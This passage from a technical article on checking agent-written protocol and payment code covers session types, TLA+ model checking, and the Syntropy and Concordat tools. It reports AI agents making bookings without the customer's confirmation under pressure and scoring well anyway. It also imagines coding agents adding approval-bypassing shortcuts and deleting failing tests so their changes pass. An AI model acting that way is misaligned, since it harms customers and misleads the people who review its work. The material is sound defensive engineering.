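The compiler is more lenient if the agent deletes the end of the conversation. A function that sends capture and then returns compiles with only a warning, because affine values may go unused. The abandoned channel cancels itself, and the service gets an error instead of waiting forever. Kokke defends this choice by arguing that programs crash and connections fail, so a session can stop at any point anyway. Rumpsteak, the library that Cutner, Yoshida and Vassor present in *Deadlock-Free Asynchronous Message Reordering in Rust with Multiparty Session Types* (2021), is stricter. The programmer writes the conversation as a function that has to return an End value, which the program can obtain only by completing the protocol. A function that stops halfway does not compile unless it exits with an error.

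Some wrong programs still pass the type checker. Kokke describes a calculator server, written with an older Rust library, that offered squaring and negation. Both operations take a number and return a number, and the library discarded their labels, so the compiler could not tell them apart. The server's code handled them in the wrong order but still compiled, and a client that asked for the square of 42 got −42. Void and refund could be confused in the same way if both took an amount and returned an amount. Kokke's library represents the options as a Rust sum type, so the compiler checks the labels.

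A service that receives "void", takes the money anyway and replies "released" passes the check, because labels don't constrain what a program does with a message.

The typing rules also let a program accept more messages than its type requires. An agent working on the payment service could add code that handles a refund straight after the approval, and the service would still match its type. A shop that has passed its own check cannot send that message, but an unchecked client can. The Rust libraries are stricter. A new branch needs a new variant in the protocol's sum type, so the agent would have to edit the protocol itself, which a team can protect in the same way as the file of payment types.

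### Three or more parties

Duality applies only to exchanges between two parties. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) gives the example of two buyers who pool their money for an expensive book. The first buyer sends the title to the seller, the seller quotes a price to both buyers, the first buyer tells the second how much she can contribute, and the second accepts or declines. Splitting this exchange into three two-party sessions loses the order of messages across sessions, so no session's type records that the second buyer should decide only after hearing from both the seller and the first buyer.

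Their solution is to write one global type for the whole conversation and derive each participant's local type from it, a step called projection. Suppose the payment service also tells a warehouse whether to ship. After approval, the global type is:

```
Shop → Service : { capture. Service → Warehouse : ship.   end,
                   void.    Service → Warehouse : cancel. end }
```

At each step, projection gives the sender a choice and the receiver a matching set of messages to accept. Anyone not involved in the step gets whatever the branches have in common for them. The local types are:

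```
Shop:       Service ⊕{ capture. end, void. end }
Service:    Shop &{ capture. Warehouse ⊕ ship.   end,
                    void.    Warehouse ⊕ cancel. end }
Warehouse:  Service &{ ship. end, cancel. end }
```

The warehouse does not see the shop's choice, so its local type has to combine the two branches. The 2008 system required the branches to look identical to any participant not involved in the choice, and it would reject this protocol because ship and cancel differ. Later systems use a more permissive rule, full merging, which accepts the protocol because the warehouse can tell from the message it receives which branch it is in.

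Suppose the agent decides that a voided payment need not involve the warehouse. If it deletes the cancel message from the service's code, the code no longer matches the service's local type. If it deletes the message from the global type instead, projection fails because the warehouse would have to wait for a message in one branch and be finished in the other, with no way to know which branch applies. Catching these errors is useful because each program can look reasonable on its own.

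*Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2024) reports that several published safety proofs for full merging were wrong. The proofs assumed that any two participants' views of each other would be mirror images, as in a binary session. That fails when, for example, a message from the warehouse to the shop depends on what the service sent the warehouse. The theorem and the projection algorithm were correct, and the paper repairs the proof by comparing every local type with the global type instead of comparing local types in pairs. A team that relies on a checker also relies on proofs like these, although a bug in the library is probably a larger everyday risk.

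### From a protocol to a library

Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn list implementations for over 25 languages and tools, including Java, TypeScript, Python and Go. In Rumpsteak, which is for Rust, the developer writes the global type in Scribble, a language for describing protocols. The tool projects it to one state machine per participant and generates Rust types from each machine. The developer then writes the programs, and the ordinary Rust compiler checks them against the generated types. *Session Types for the Transport Layer* (2024) describes an implementation of the internet protocol TCP whose protocol types are structures that hold no data, so they exist only for the type checker.

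The compiler therefore checks the order and type of messages and that no channel is used twice. At run time the program checks which reply has arrived and whether the other side is still connected. Languages without affine values, such as TypeScript, leave more checks to run time. A library for such a language can generate one class per step and let the compiler check the order of calls, but reuse of an old channel is detected only at run time, as with the payment classes.

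### What the types guarantee and what they assume

Honda and colleagues prove that if programs pass the check, then within a session no participant receives a message it isn't ready for, the messages follow the global type, and the session never gets stuck. The proofs assume that every participant passed the check against the same global type and that messages from one sender on one channel arrive in order.

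The third property, progress, also requires that every participant needed to start a session joins and that no program interleaves one session with another. For example, the shop and the service might use one session for a payment and another for the daily report. If the shop waits for the report before it sends capture, and the service waits for capture before it sends the report, both wait forever even though they follow both session types. Kokke's approach prevents such circular waits if programs open channels only with a function that starts a new thread and connects it by a single channel. That restriction also rules out some circular designs that would have worked, and Rust programs can bypass it.

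A refund raises a related problem because it usually comes days after the capture. The shop will not keep a channel open that long, so the refund takes place in a new session, and the types don't connect it to the old one. The shop and the service have to load the payment's state from their databases, and either could load the wrong row, as in the typestate version.

Most session type systems also assume that participants and networks are perfectly reliable, as Barwell, Hou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures*. Their tool, Teatrino, lets the global type include a branch for a participant's crash, and generates Scala code that must handle the crash. In the payment example, a crash branch after the approval could make the service release the reserved money and tell the warehouse to cancel. The theory still assumes that a crashed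 program never returns and that whoever is waiting for its message can detect the crash. But real servers restart, and a slow server can look the same as a crashed one to the program waiting for it.

Time limits are a partial answer. *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (Hou, Lagaillardie and Yoshida, 2024) adds a time window to each message. In one example, a satellite sends data between 6.5 and 6.9 time units after the start, while the server listens only between 6 and 6.3. The system raises a timeout, notifies every participant and ends the whole session, so neither side is left stuck. The paper's Rust library checks at compile time that each send has a matching receive with time limits, and handles timeouts at run time.

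Ending the session keeps the programs from hanging, but if time runs out just after the shop has sent the capture message, the shop doesn't know whether the service took the money. The code still needs a state such as CapturePending and a later query to find out.

Protocols also change, and the two sides rarely update at the same time. Session types have a rule for this, called subtyping, under which a program can safely accept more kinds of message than before, or send fewer. If the payment service adds a partial refund request that shops may use, old shops continue to work. If it adds a new reply, such as "partially captured", every old shop may receive a message it cannot handle, so the shops have to change first. The compiler can't enforce that order when each company builds its own program from its own copy of the protocol. *Multiparty Session Types for Safe Runtime Adaptation in an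 Actor Language* (2021) covers programs that change while they are running, a setting in which its system needs a separate check on the local types because projection alone does not guarantee safety.

The shop's team usually cannot type-check the payment service, since it belongs to another company. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues built a tool that generates a monitor from a session type. The monitor is a program that passes messages between the two parties and reports the first message that breaks the protocol. The parties can be written in any programming language. A monitor in front of the payment service would stop the early refund from an unchecked client.

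Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that a monitor that observes only the messages cannot both report every program that violates the type and avoid flagging correct ones. Their monitor never flags a correct program, so it has to miss some faulty ones. For example, a monitor cannot find a bug on a path that the program has not yet taken.

### Syntropy: a model that writes protocols

Once a team has a protocol checker, it can ask a language model to write protocol changes and let the checker filter them. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes Syntropy, a system that does this. Given one participant's session type, Syntropy writes refinements, which are replacement types that don't require the other participants to change. A refinement may accept more messages, send fewer, or reorder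 messages where this cannot cause a deadlock. For example, a program that waits for an update from client p and then one from client q can usually receive them in the opposite order.

Even a small change can deadlock the system, for example if the program stops accepting q's updates while q still sends them. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one type refines another when messages wait in queues, so the available checkers accept only valid refinements but also reject some valid ones.

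Syntropy runs a quick test after each token (a small unit of text) the model writes and discards any partial output that cannot lead to a valid refinement. When the model has finished a type, a full checker decides whether to keep it.

The training data had 704 protocols, 100 from published research and 604 synthetic, with 10,800 pairs of a protocol and a refinement. The test set had 100 other protocols. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

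| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training | Grammatical output | Valid refinements among grammatical output | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the two checks | 85.0% | 60.4% | 8.6 million |
| With the two checks | 96.7% | 99.2% | 27.5 million |

Without the training or the checks, 9.7 percent were valid. With both, five open models reached between 95.6 and 99.5 percent. The final filter uses the same decision procedure as the checker that scored the results, so the rise from 60.4 to 99.2 percent mainly reflects the filter removing what the checker would have rejected. The 60.4 percent is a better guide to what the trained model can do by itself.

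Li, Hou and Yoshida also gave the same prompts to two much larger models without extra training. GPT-5.5 produced refinements for 18 percent of the test protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4 percent, while the trained models covered all of them. Of the larger models' grammatical output, 99.3 and 95.7 percent respectively was valid. The prompts were designed for the trained models, and stronger models have appeared since, so the gap in coverage may be a poor guide to what a current model could do with a better prompt.

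A valid refinement can still be a bad change. A refinement may send fewer kinds of message, so a shop that can never request a refund is a valid refinement of the shop in the payment example. Syntropy could propose that change and the checker would accept it. The system would not deadlock, but customers could not get refunds. Subtyping keeps the message exchange safe, but somebody still has to decide which messages the business needs.

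### Concordat: enforcing the protocol on a model

Sometimes one party to the conversation is a language model, such as a customer service agent that can cancel bookings or issue refunds. No compiler can check what a model will do next, so *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) moves the check to run time. In this Python library, the developer writes an agent as a class whose methods are the tools the model can use, and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to.

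Sikaroudi's refund agent starts by verifying the customer's identity. If that succeeds, the agent moves to the state "verified", and if it fails, to "denied". In "verified", the model can propose a refund, which leads to "awaiting_approval", where only a person can approve or reject it. On every turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool, the library rejects the call before any of the tool's code runs. Concordat also keeps budgets for tokens and tool calls. An agent that hands work to another gives up part of its budget, much as in Khan's Rust library.

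Concordat checks the protocol when the program defines the class. Every state must be reachable from the start and have a legal route to a final state. The library also checks subclasses, which extend an existing class. For example, a team might publish an approved refund agent for other teams to extend, and one of those teams, or a coding agent, might add a shortcut.

The library rejects a subclass that can bypass its parent's protocol. It explores the subclass's states and tracks which parent states each one could correspond to, ignoring actions the parent lacks. The check fails if the subclass takes a parent's action at the wrong time or enters a parent's state by a route the parent does not allow. In Sikaroudi's example, the subclass FastRefundAgent adds a tool that jumps straight to "refunded". The error message shows that route next to the required one, which goes through identity check,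 proposal and approval. A step that needs a person in the parent must also need one in the subclass.

This check would catch an early refund that uses the parent's state names. But it compares only the names of states and does not examine what a tool does. A subclass could add a tool that is legal in "verified", pays the customer and leaves the state unchanged, and Concordat would accept it. Reviewers still need to read any new tool that moves money.

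Sikaroudi tested the library on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another serves them. The airline's rules require an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. In the ordinary tasks, customers readily agree, and neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then made the simulated customers impatient. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, they refused to say yes and told it to get on with it. They said yes only if it asked again.

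| Model and agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1, standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1, Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The differences in tasks passed are small enough to be due to chance. In most of the tasks that only the standard Haiku agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the impatient customer to a person. Before running gpt-4.1, Sikaroudi added three sentences to the instructions telling the agent to ask again instead.

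The benchmark's own scoring missed most of the violations because it checks only the final state, not whether the agent skipped a step. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of those still got full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

Sikaroudi warns that the Concordat agent's zeros are weak evidence. The gate that unlocks the booking tools and the metric that counts violations both check for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the customer's last message, so the agent could not have scored anything but zero. The stronger evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule, and that enforcement did not clearly reduce the number of completed tasks. Sikaroudi checked the standard agent's violations by reading the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. The word test would also accept "yes, but not that one", so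 for real use Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button.

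## Model checking: exploring every reachable state

Types can't stop two of the shop's servers from refunding the same database row. A model checker can find that error because it works on a description of the whole system, including both servers and the database, and tries every possible order of their steps.

### The payment machine in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing state machines, which Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s. A TLA+ model lists the system's variables, gives an initial condition and defines a next-state relation. The payment could look like this, with amounts in dollars:

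```
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES state, captured, refunded

Init == state = "Created" /\ captured = 0 /\ refunded = 0

Authorize == /\ state = "Created"
             /\ state' = "Authorized"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<captured, refunded>>

Capture   == /\ state = "Authorized"
             /\ state' = "Captured"
             /\ captured' = 100
             /\ UNCHANGED refunded

Void      == /\ state = "Authorized"
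             /\ state' = "Voided"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<captured, refunded>>

Refund    == /\ state = "Captured"
             /\ state' = "Refunded"
             /\ refunded' = 100
             /\ UNCHANGED captured

Next == Authorize \/ Capture \/ Void \/ Refund

NoOverRefund == refunded <= captured
```

The sign `==` defines a name, `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". A variable with a prime, such as `state'`, stands for the variable's value after the step. Refund is possible only when the state is Captured, and it changes the state to Refunded and the refunded amount to 100. Each action has to specify the next value of every variable, so Refund ends with `UNCHANGED captured`. Next allows any step that at least one of the four actions allows, so it is the payment table written as a formula.

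The last line is the invariant that the shop never pays back more than it has collected. The captured amount replaces the earlier yes-or-no variable `taken`. Every payment is for $100 to keep the model small.

### How the checker searches

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, uses breadth-first search. It keeps a queue of states that it still has to explore and a set of all the states it has seen. It tests the invariant on the initial states, adds them to both, and then repeats these steps until the queue is empty:

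1. Take the oldest state from the queue.
2. Compute every state that Next allows after it.
3. Discard those that are already in the set.
4. Test the invariant on each new state. If it fails, stop and report the path to that state.
5. Otherwise add the new state to the queue and the set, and record which state it came from.

For the payment, the search takes five rounds. Each state below gives the status, the captured amount and the refunded amount.

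| State taken from the queue | Possible actions | New states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created, 0, 0 | authorize | Authorized, 0, 0 |
| Authorized, 0, 0 | capture, void | Captured, 100, 0 and Voided, 0, 0 |
| Captured, 100, 0 | refund | Refunded, 100, 100 |
| Voided, 0, 0 | none | none |
| Refunded, 100, 100 | none | none |

TLC finds five states and no violation. By default, it would report Voided as a deadlock because no action is possible there, so the engineer has to specify that payments may end.

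Now suppose the agent widens the condition in Refund to `state \in {"Authorized", "Captured"}`, the same mistake as in the refund function. When TLC takes Authorized from the queue, it finds a third next state, in which the shop has captured nothing and refunded 100. The invariant fails, and TLC reports the path:

```
Invariant NoOverRefund is violated.
State 1: Initial    state = "Created",    captured = 0, refunded = 0
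State 2: Authorize  state = "Authorized", captured = 0, refunded = 0
State 3: Refund     state = "Refunded",   captured = 0, refunded = 100
```

The queue returns states in order of their distance from the start, so no shorter path leads to a violation. That makes the report easy to act on. It shows which action went wrong and in which state, so an agent can use it much like a compiler error. The invariant, like the payment types, belongs in a protected file.

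### State explosion

The payment model has only five states, but models grow quickly when they contain several things that change independently. Two payments have 5 × 5 = 25 combined states, and ten have 9,765,625. Numeric values also add states. If the shop allows partial refunds in cents, a single $100 payment has 10,004 states, nearly all of them Captured with a different refunded total.

A common test case is two-phase commit, a protocol in which several databases agree whether to carry out or cancel a transaction. With four participants, its standard TLA+ model has 1,568 distinct states, and TLC checks them in about two seconds. With eight participants it has 1,745,408, and TLC takes about 50 seconds on one processor core of a laptop. Each extra participant multiplies the count by almost six. At that rate, twelve participants would have about two billion states and take TLC about 15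 hours. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) includes a leader election whose state count grows in a similar way, from 38 with three computers to more than a million with nine.

Engineers therefore check a bounded instance, a version of the system with small fixed sizes. The payment amount might be 3 cents instead of 10,000, which is enough for no refund, a partial one and a full one. The bet is that a design error usually shows up in a small instance if it exists at all. The bet can fail, and the shop's two servers are an example. Suppose each server reads the status from the database and later pays the refund on the strength of what it read:

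```
Read(s)   == /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![s] = state]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<state, captured, refunded>>

Refund(s) == /\ copy[s] = "Captured"
             /\ state' = "Refunded"
             /\ refunded' = refunded + 100
             /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![s] = "none"]
             /\ UNCHANGED captured
```

Here `copy[s]` is the status that server s last read, and the other actions don't change it. The invariant holds with one server, but with two, TLC finds a six-step counterexample: authorize, capture, server A reads, server B reads, A refunds, B refunds. At the end, the shop has captured 100 and refunded 200. Adding `state = "Captured"` to the condition in Refund removes the error. In the real shop, the conditional database update has the same effect.

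Checks of published models have missed errors in the same way. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a TLA+ model of MongoDB that let one transaction use two routers with different read timestamps, which broke the isolation between transactions. An agent found the error while the model was being prepared for the benchmark. The published check had missed it because its instance had only one router. Engineers choosing instance sizes should include at least two of everything that can act at the same time.

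### Symmetry and symbolic checking

Some states differ only in names. For example, a state where server A has read the row and server B has not is essentially the same as one with the servers swapped. Symmetry reduction explores only one state from each such group. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (2024) gives the example of two counters that each run from 0 to 2, where symmetry reduction cuts 9 states to 6. For ten interchangeable payments, it would cut 9,765,625 states to 1,001, the number of ways to distribute ten payments over five statuses. The engineer has to declare which parts of the model are interchangeable. If the model treats one server differently, for example by letting the lowest-numbered server go first, declaring the servers interchangeable is wrong, and TLC may skip states that matter.

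Symbolic checking avoids listing states altogether. It turns the question into a formula for an SMT solver, the kind of program that also checks refinement types. To ask whether the payment can break its invariant in two steps, the checker asks the solver for three states that satisfy

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ ¬NoOverRefund(s₂)

where ¬ means "not". For the correct model there is no solution. For the agent's version the solver returns Created, Authorized and Refunded. The amount can be an unknown positive number instead of 100, so one query covers every possible amount. *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* describes how to make the translation for TLA+. It reduces a model to a small core language, and then to constraints that have a solution exactly when the original formula does. Apalache is a checker that works this way.

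The formula covers only runs of a chosen length. To cover runs of any length, the solver can use induction, but NoOverRefund alone is too weak for the proof. It allows an unreachable state, Captured with a captured amount of 0, from which a refund would violate it. The engineer therefore adds the condition that a Captured payment has a captured amount of 100. If amounts can only be 0 or 100, the proof then succeeds. Finding the missing condition is easy in this example but hard for a large protocol. Cheng and colleagues give agents both TLC and Apalache for this purpose, so that the agents can use each counterexample to work out what to add.

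### Safety and liveness

NoOverRefund is a safety property, and a system that does nothing satisfies every property of this kind. In one level of the game that Mészáros and colleagues built around their leader election, a typo prevents any step at all, and the safety check still passes. Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens. The shop might require that it never leaves a customer's money reserved forever:

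```
state = "Authorized" ~> state \in {"Captured", "Voided"}
```

The sign `~>` means "leads to". Rust's types could not enforce this rule, because affine values may go unused. The payment model fails TLC's check of the rule, because a payment can stay Authorized while nothing further happens. TLA+ permits such runs unless the engineer adds a fairness assumption. Weak fairness, the mildest form, requires that an action eventually occur if it stays possible.

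Assuming weak fairness for capture and void together makes the property hold, but this nearly amounts to assuming the property itself. It is better to model whatever makes the property true in the real shop, such as a nightly job that voids old reservations, and to assume fairness only for that job. If an agent later removes the job from the model, TLC reports the stuck payment. A liveness counterexample is an endless run, so TLC shows the steps that lead to a loop or to a state that never changes again. Liveness checks take longer than invariant checks and can miss violations if symmetry reduction is on.

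TLA+ can also restrict single steps, for example by requiring that the refunded amount never falls. Computer Things' *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) explains that every TLA+ property must hold for each run by itself. That excludes statements about what is possible, such as "a customer can get a refund". It also excludes comparisons between runs, such as "one customer's payments never affect what another customer sees", and real-time limits, such as "the refund arrives within 14 days".

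An engineer can get around the first gap by having TLC check the claim that no payment is ever Refunded, which should fail. The counterexample is then a path to a refund. If the check passes, refunds have become impossible, which is the harmful change that Syntropy's refinement checker would accept. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) uses this technique on software that lets one client at a time hold a lock. Its model includes the deliberately false claim that no second session ever acquires the lock, and the model counts as meaningful only if that check fails.

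### What the engineer writes in each language

TLA+ is the best known of several languages for model checking, which differ in how closely the model resembles ordinary code and how much of the system the tool covers.

| Language | What the engineer writes | What the tool examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLA+ | Formulas that relate the current state to the next | Every reachable state of a chosen instance (TLC), or every run up to a chosen length (Apalache) |
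| Quint | A similar model in a typed, program-like syntax | Random runs in a simulator, or a full search in a model checker |
| P | State machines that exchange events, and monitors that detect broken rules | Many different orders of events, usually a sample |
| Alloy | Sets of objects, relations between them, and constraints | Every arrangement of objects up to a chosen size |
| Stateright | A model in Rust, with functions that list the actions and compute the next state | Every reachable state of that model |

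Quint's main advantage over TLA+ for most programmers is its syntax. The refund action looks like this:

```
action refund = all {
  state == "Captured",
  state' = "Refunded",
  refunded' = 100,
  captured' = captured,
}
```

Quint also has a type checker, so a misspelled variable causes an error before any search begins. P suits systems built from message handlers. A clean run in P is weaker evidence than a clean run in TLC, because P normally tries only a sample of the possible event orderings. Alloy is strongest on structure. It could show, for example, whether the shop's database rules allow a refund for one order to be linked to a payment for another.

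A Stateright model is Rust code, so it compiles with the rest of the project and can run as an ordinary test. Stateright also has a direct way to state that something is possible, which TLA+ lacks. The model can still differ from the production code, even though both are in Rust. Kani, another tool for Rust, checks the production functions, but only for inputs and loops up to a fixed size. *Formal*, a tool based on the proof language Lean, tries to prove properties of a state machine that the agent writes in Lean, and also explores the machine's reachable states up to a certain depth.

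Agents now write these languages fluently, so syntax matters less than it did. A person still has to read the invariants, though, so the shortest and clearest notation is probably best.

### Adding the check to an agent's build

Eisele (2026) applies model checking to a small example in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*. A shop has one item in stock, and two callers want to reserve it. The stock must never become negative. The first version of the Java code checks that the stock is above zero and then subtracts one. Each operation is safe by itself, but both callers can pass the check before either subtracts, which takes the stock to −1.

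Testing the arithmetic with a thousand different stock values cannot reveal that two callers can both reserve the last item, because the arithmetic is correct. A model of this bug needs only the stock level and each caller's position in the code. It has 11 reachable states, and one of them, four steps from the start, has a stock of −1. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the model checker found the sequence that leads to the double reservation. The fix in Java is to check the stock and subtract from it in one indivisible operation, which turns the model's two steps into one.

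Eisele wants the rule in the build because the next agent to edit the class may never see the conversation that produced it. But if an agent reintroduces the race in the Java file without changing the model, TLC rechecks the same model and finds no error. So whenever the modelled code changes, the build must either run tests that compare the code with the model or require a new review of the model.

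Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package of instructions and scripts for several coding agents, takes the second approach. If a project already has models, the agent reads how the source has changed since each model was last checked, reruns the checks, and compares the results with a record of what each model guaranteed before. It also introduces mistakes on purpose to test whether the properties catch them. It can add the checks to the project's server pipeline, and it changes production code only if the user asks. Because the same agent may update both the model and the code, a person still needs to review changes to the properties.

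Keles, Menon and colleagues describe a fuller arrangement in *Closing the verification loop*. At the monitoring company Datadog, agents built a data-streaming system called Helix. Written design decisions became TLA+ specifications, and the invariants in those specifications became Rust checks that several tools share. After a change, the agent first runs a simulation of the production code with artificial faults, which takes about 5 seconds. Stateright's search takes 30 to 60 seconds, and Kani takes about 60. The simulation was the most useful check because it runs the real code. For example, it found that the system discarded data from memory before safely writing it to disk. The model provides precise invariants for the simulation to test.

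Brooker's lock software had a model check of two clients that covered 10,198,126 states, along with proofs, simulations and deliberate mistakes to confirm that the tests would catch them. The work took about three hours of Brooker's time and a day of an agent's, and Brooker did not read any of the implementation. Brooker would not apply the same standard to most business logic. For the payment machine, however, a 30-line model with one invariant takes little work, and TLC checks it in about the time the tool takes to start.

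### Does cheap proof make the search obsolete?

Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, argues that model checking a bounded instance may no longer be the practical choice it was when a full proof took so much expert work. Model checking gave engineers perhaps 80 percent of the confidence of a full proof for 20 percent of the effort. Proofs of system correctness need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics, and AI became much better at them in the summer of 2026. A team can now pay for a decent chance of a complete proof. People may be unable to follow the proof, but that matters little if the team trusts the program that checks it.

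Recent results support the premise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. That work covers only single-threaded code, as Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out, so it doesn't address races such as the double refund. For concurrent systems, the best model that Cheng and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 difficult properties of real protocols and systems. Three attempts at all 12 specifications cost $329 in total. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by a member of Cheng's team, reports that current agents can already prove easier classics such as Byzantine Paxos, a protocol for reaching agreement when some computers misbehave.

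Helwer writes that symbolic checkers have been more powerful than finite-state checkers such as TLC since the 1990s, and that processor designers would not consider anything else. TLC survived because any programmer can understand breadth-first search, while a small change to a formula can make a solver go from answering in under a second to not finishing. Helwer doubts that this is enough to keep finite-state checking relevant. Finite-state checkers can also generate tests from a model and check logs of real runs against it, but both uses are hard to add to an existing system because few systems let a test control the exact order of events. Helwer therefore expects the field to divide between proof and simulators that run the whole program under full control.

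The argument is weaker for a system like the payment workflow. Its model has only five states, so the search covers all of them and a proof would add nothing. Many business workflows are about this size. Proof becomes necessary when the number of servers or messages has no limit.

Even in larger systems, a counterexample from a model checker is more useful than a failed proof. Most of the failures that Cheng and colleagues recorded, 1,455 attempts, were incomplete proofs, which don't show whether the property is false or the prover stopped too early. A counterexample shows that the property is false, and it is short enough for a person to read. In practice the two methods work together. To verify two widely used libraries for keeping servers in agreement, Antithesis alternated between model checking, testing and proof attempts, and each exposed errors in the code or gaps in the model.

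Model checking also gives feedback before anyone has written code. Moreira, in *Reliable Software in the LLM Era*, describes a change to Malachite, software that lets a group of computers agree on a result even if some of them are malicious. An agent translated an expert's English description into Quint, and the team explored the model by asking whether particular situations could occur. They also gave the model more malicious computers than the design tolerates, to check that disagreement became possible, as it should in a realistic model. In one afternoon they found two small errors in the English description. A proof would have come later, after the team had settled what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, choosing the model and the properties becomes the bottleneck.

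Test generation was also practical for Malachite, where an agent wrote code that replays scenarios from the model in the real program and compares the results. These tests now run in the project's build. But Malachite's team had designed much of it in Quint from the beginning, so it was an easier case than the existing systems Helwer has in mind. The payment example is easier still, because a test can put a single payment into any state and call any action. All 20 tests for the payment table come from the model, so nobody has to think of the forbidden moves.

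## Merged states: when treating two states as one changes behaviour

A model checker takes its list of states from the model, just as a compiler takes it from the types. If a coding agent replaces Authorized and Captured with Paid in both the model and the code, the two still match, and tests generated from the new model pass. Automata theory, the mathematical study of state machines, has an exact test for whether a merge like this changes what the software permits.

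### The equivalence test

Two states are equivalent if the machine permits exactly the same sequences of actions from both. A sequence that it permits from only one of them is a distinguishing sequence, and a single example proves that the states differ. A refund distinguishes Authorized from Captured, because the machine permits it only from Captured.

The test rests on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) uses the theorem to explain how a program can learn a state machine. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are possible after both, and the smallest machine for a given set of sequences has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. After "authorize", for example, a payment can continue with a capture, a void, or a capture followed by a refund.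 After "authorize, capture", only a refund is possible. Any machine for this payment therefore needs different states for the two histories. Merging equivalent states doesn't change the permitted sequences, but merging any other two reachable states adds at least one.

Comparing sequences of actions can miss differences when one action can lead to several states. Suppose one payment service, when it approves a payment, randomly lets the shop either only capture it or only void it, while another always allows both. Both services permit the same sequences, but a shop using the first may be unable to void a payment. Bisimulation is a stricter test that distinguishes the two services. *Distributed Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2022) defines two states as bisimilar if the same actions are possible from both and each action leads to states that are again bisimilar. In the payment machine,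 each action has only one possible result, so the two tests give the same answer.

### Partition refinement by hand

If a machine has loops, you can't check whether two states are equivalent by trying every sequence. Partition refinement instead starts by assuming that all states are equivalent and splits them up where the assumption fails. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* (Jacobs and Wissmann, 2022) describes a simple version. In each round, the algorithm lists what each state permits, replaces every destination with the name of its current group, and separates the states whose entries differ. It stops when a round produces no new groups.

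| State | Round 1, all states in group X | Round 2, groups A to D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created | authorize → X | authorize → B |
| Authorized | capture → X, void → X | capture → C, void → D |
| Captured | refund → X | refund → D |
| Voided | none | none |
| Refunded | none | none |

The first round produces four different entries, so Created becomes group A, Authorized becomes B, Captured becomes C, and Voided and Refunded together become D. The second round splits no groups, so the procedure stops.

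Larger machines can need more rounds. Suppose the shop sells some goods as final sale, and payments for them have their own authorized and captured states and cannot be refunded. In round 1 the two authorized states look the same, because both permit capture and void. Round 2 separates them, because capture leads to group C from one and to group D from the other. The distinguishing sequence is a capture followed by a refund. An agent that compares only the immediately available actions would treat the two authorized states as duplicates.

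Edward Moore published an algorithm of this kind in 1956, and John Hopcroft found a much faster one in 1971, so computing the groups is no obstacle for a business workflow. Getting an accurate table to start from is harder.

### What the Paid merge permits

Merging Authorized and Captured into Paid permits an early refund, a void after capture, and a second capture. These moves correspond to the three columns of the payment table where the Authorized and Captured rows conflict, and the agent resolves each conflict by allowing the move.

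| Forbidden move that becomes legal | Shortest sequence | Result for a $100 payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund from Authorized | authorize, refund | The shop pays out $100 that it never collected |
| Void from Captured | authorize, capture, void | The record shows a void, but the shop still has the money |
| Capture from Captured | authorize, capture, capture | The shop tries to charge the customer twice |

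The original machine permits four sequences of one or more actions. The merged machine permits infinitely many, because capture now leads from Paid back to Paid. Every sequence that worked before still works, so tests of the legal moves continue to pass. Tests of the forbidden moves would fail, but after the renaming they contradict the tests of the legal moves, so an agent can delete the failing tests as outdated.

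Someone might defend the merge by saying that the extra sequences do no harm, because the order page never offers a refund on an authorized payment. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) discusses the same argument about TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Its simplified client sends Hello, receives either A then B or C then D, and sends Finished. A programmer who wants to share code might write a client that receives either A or C, followed by either B or D. This client treats "has received A" and "has received C" as the same state, so it also accepts A followed by D.

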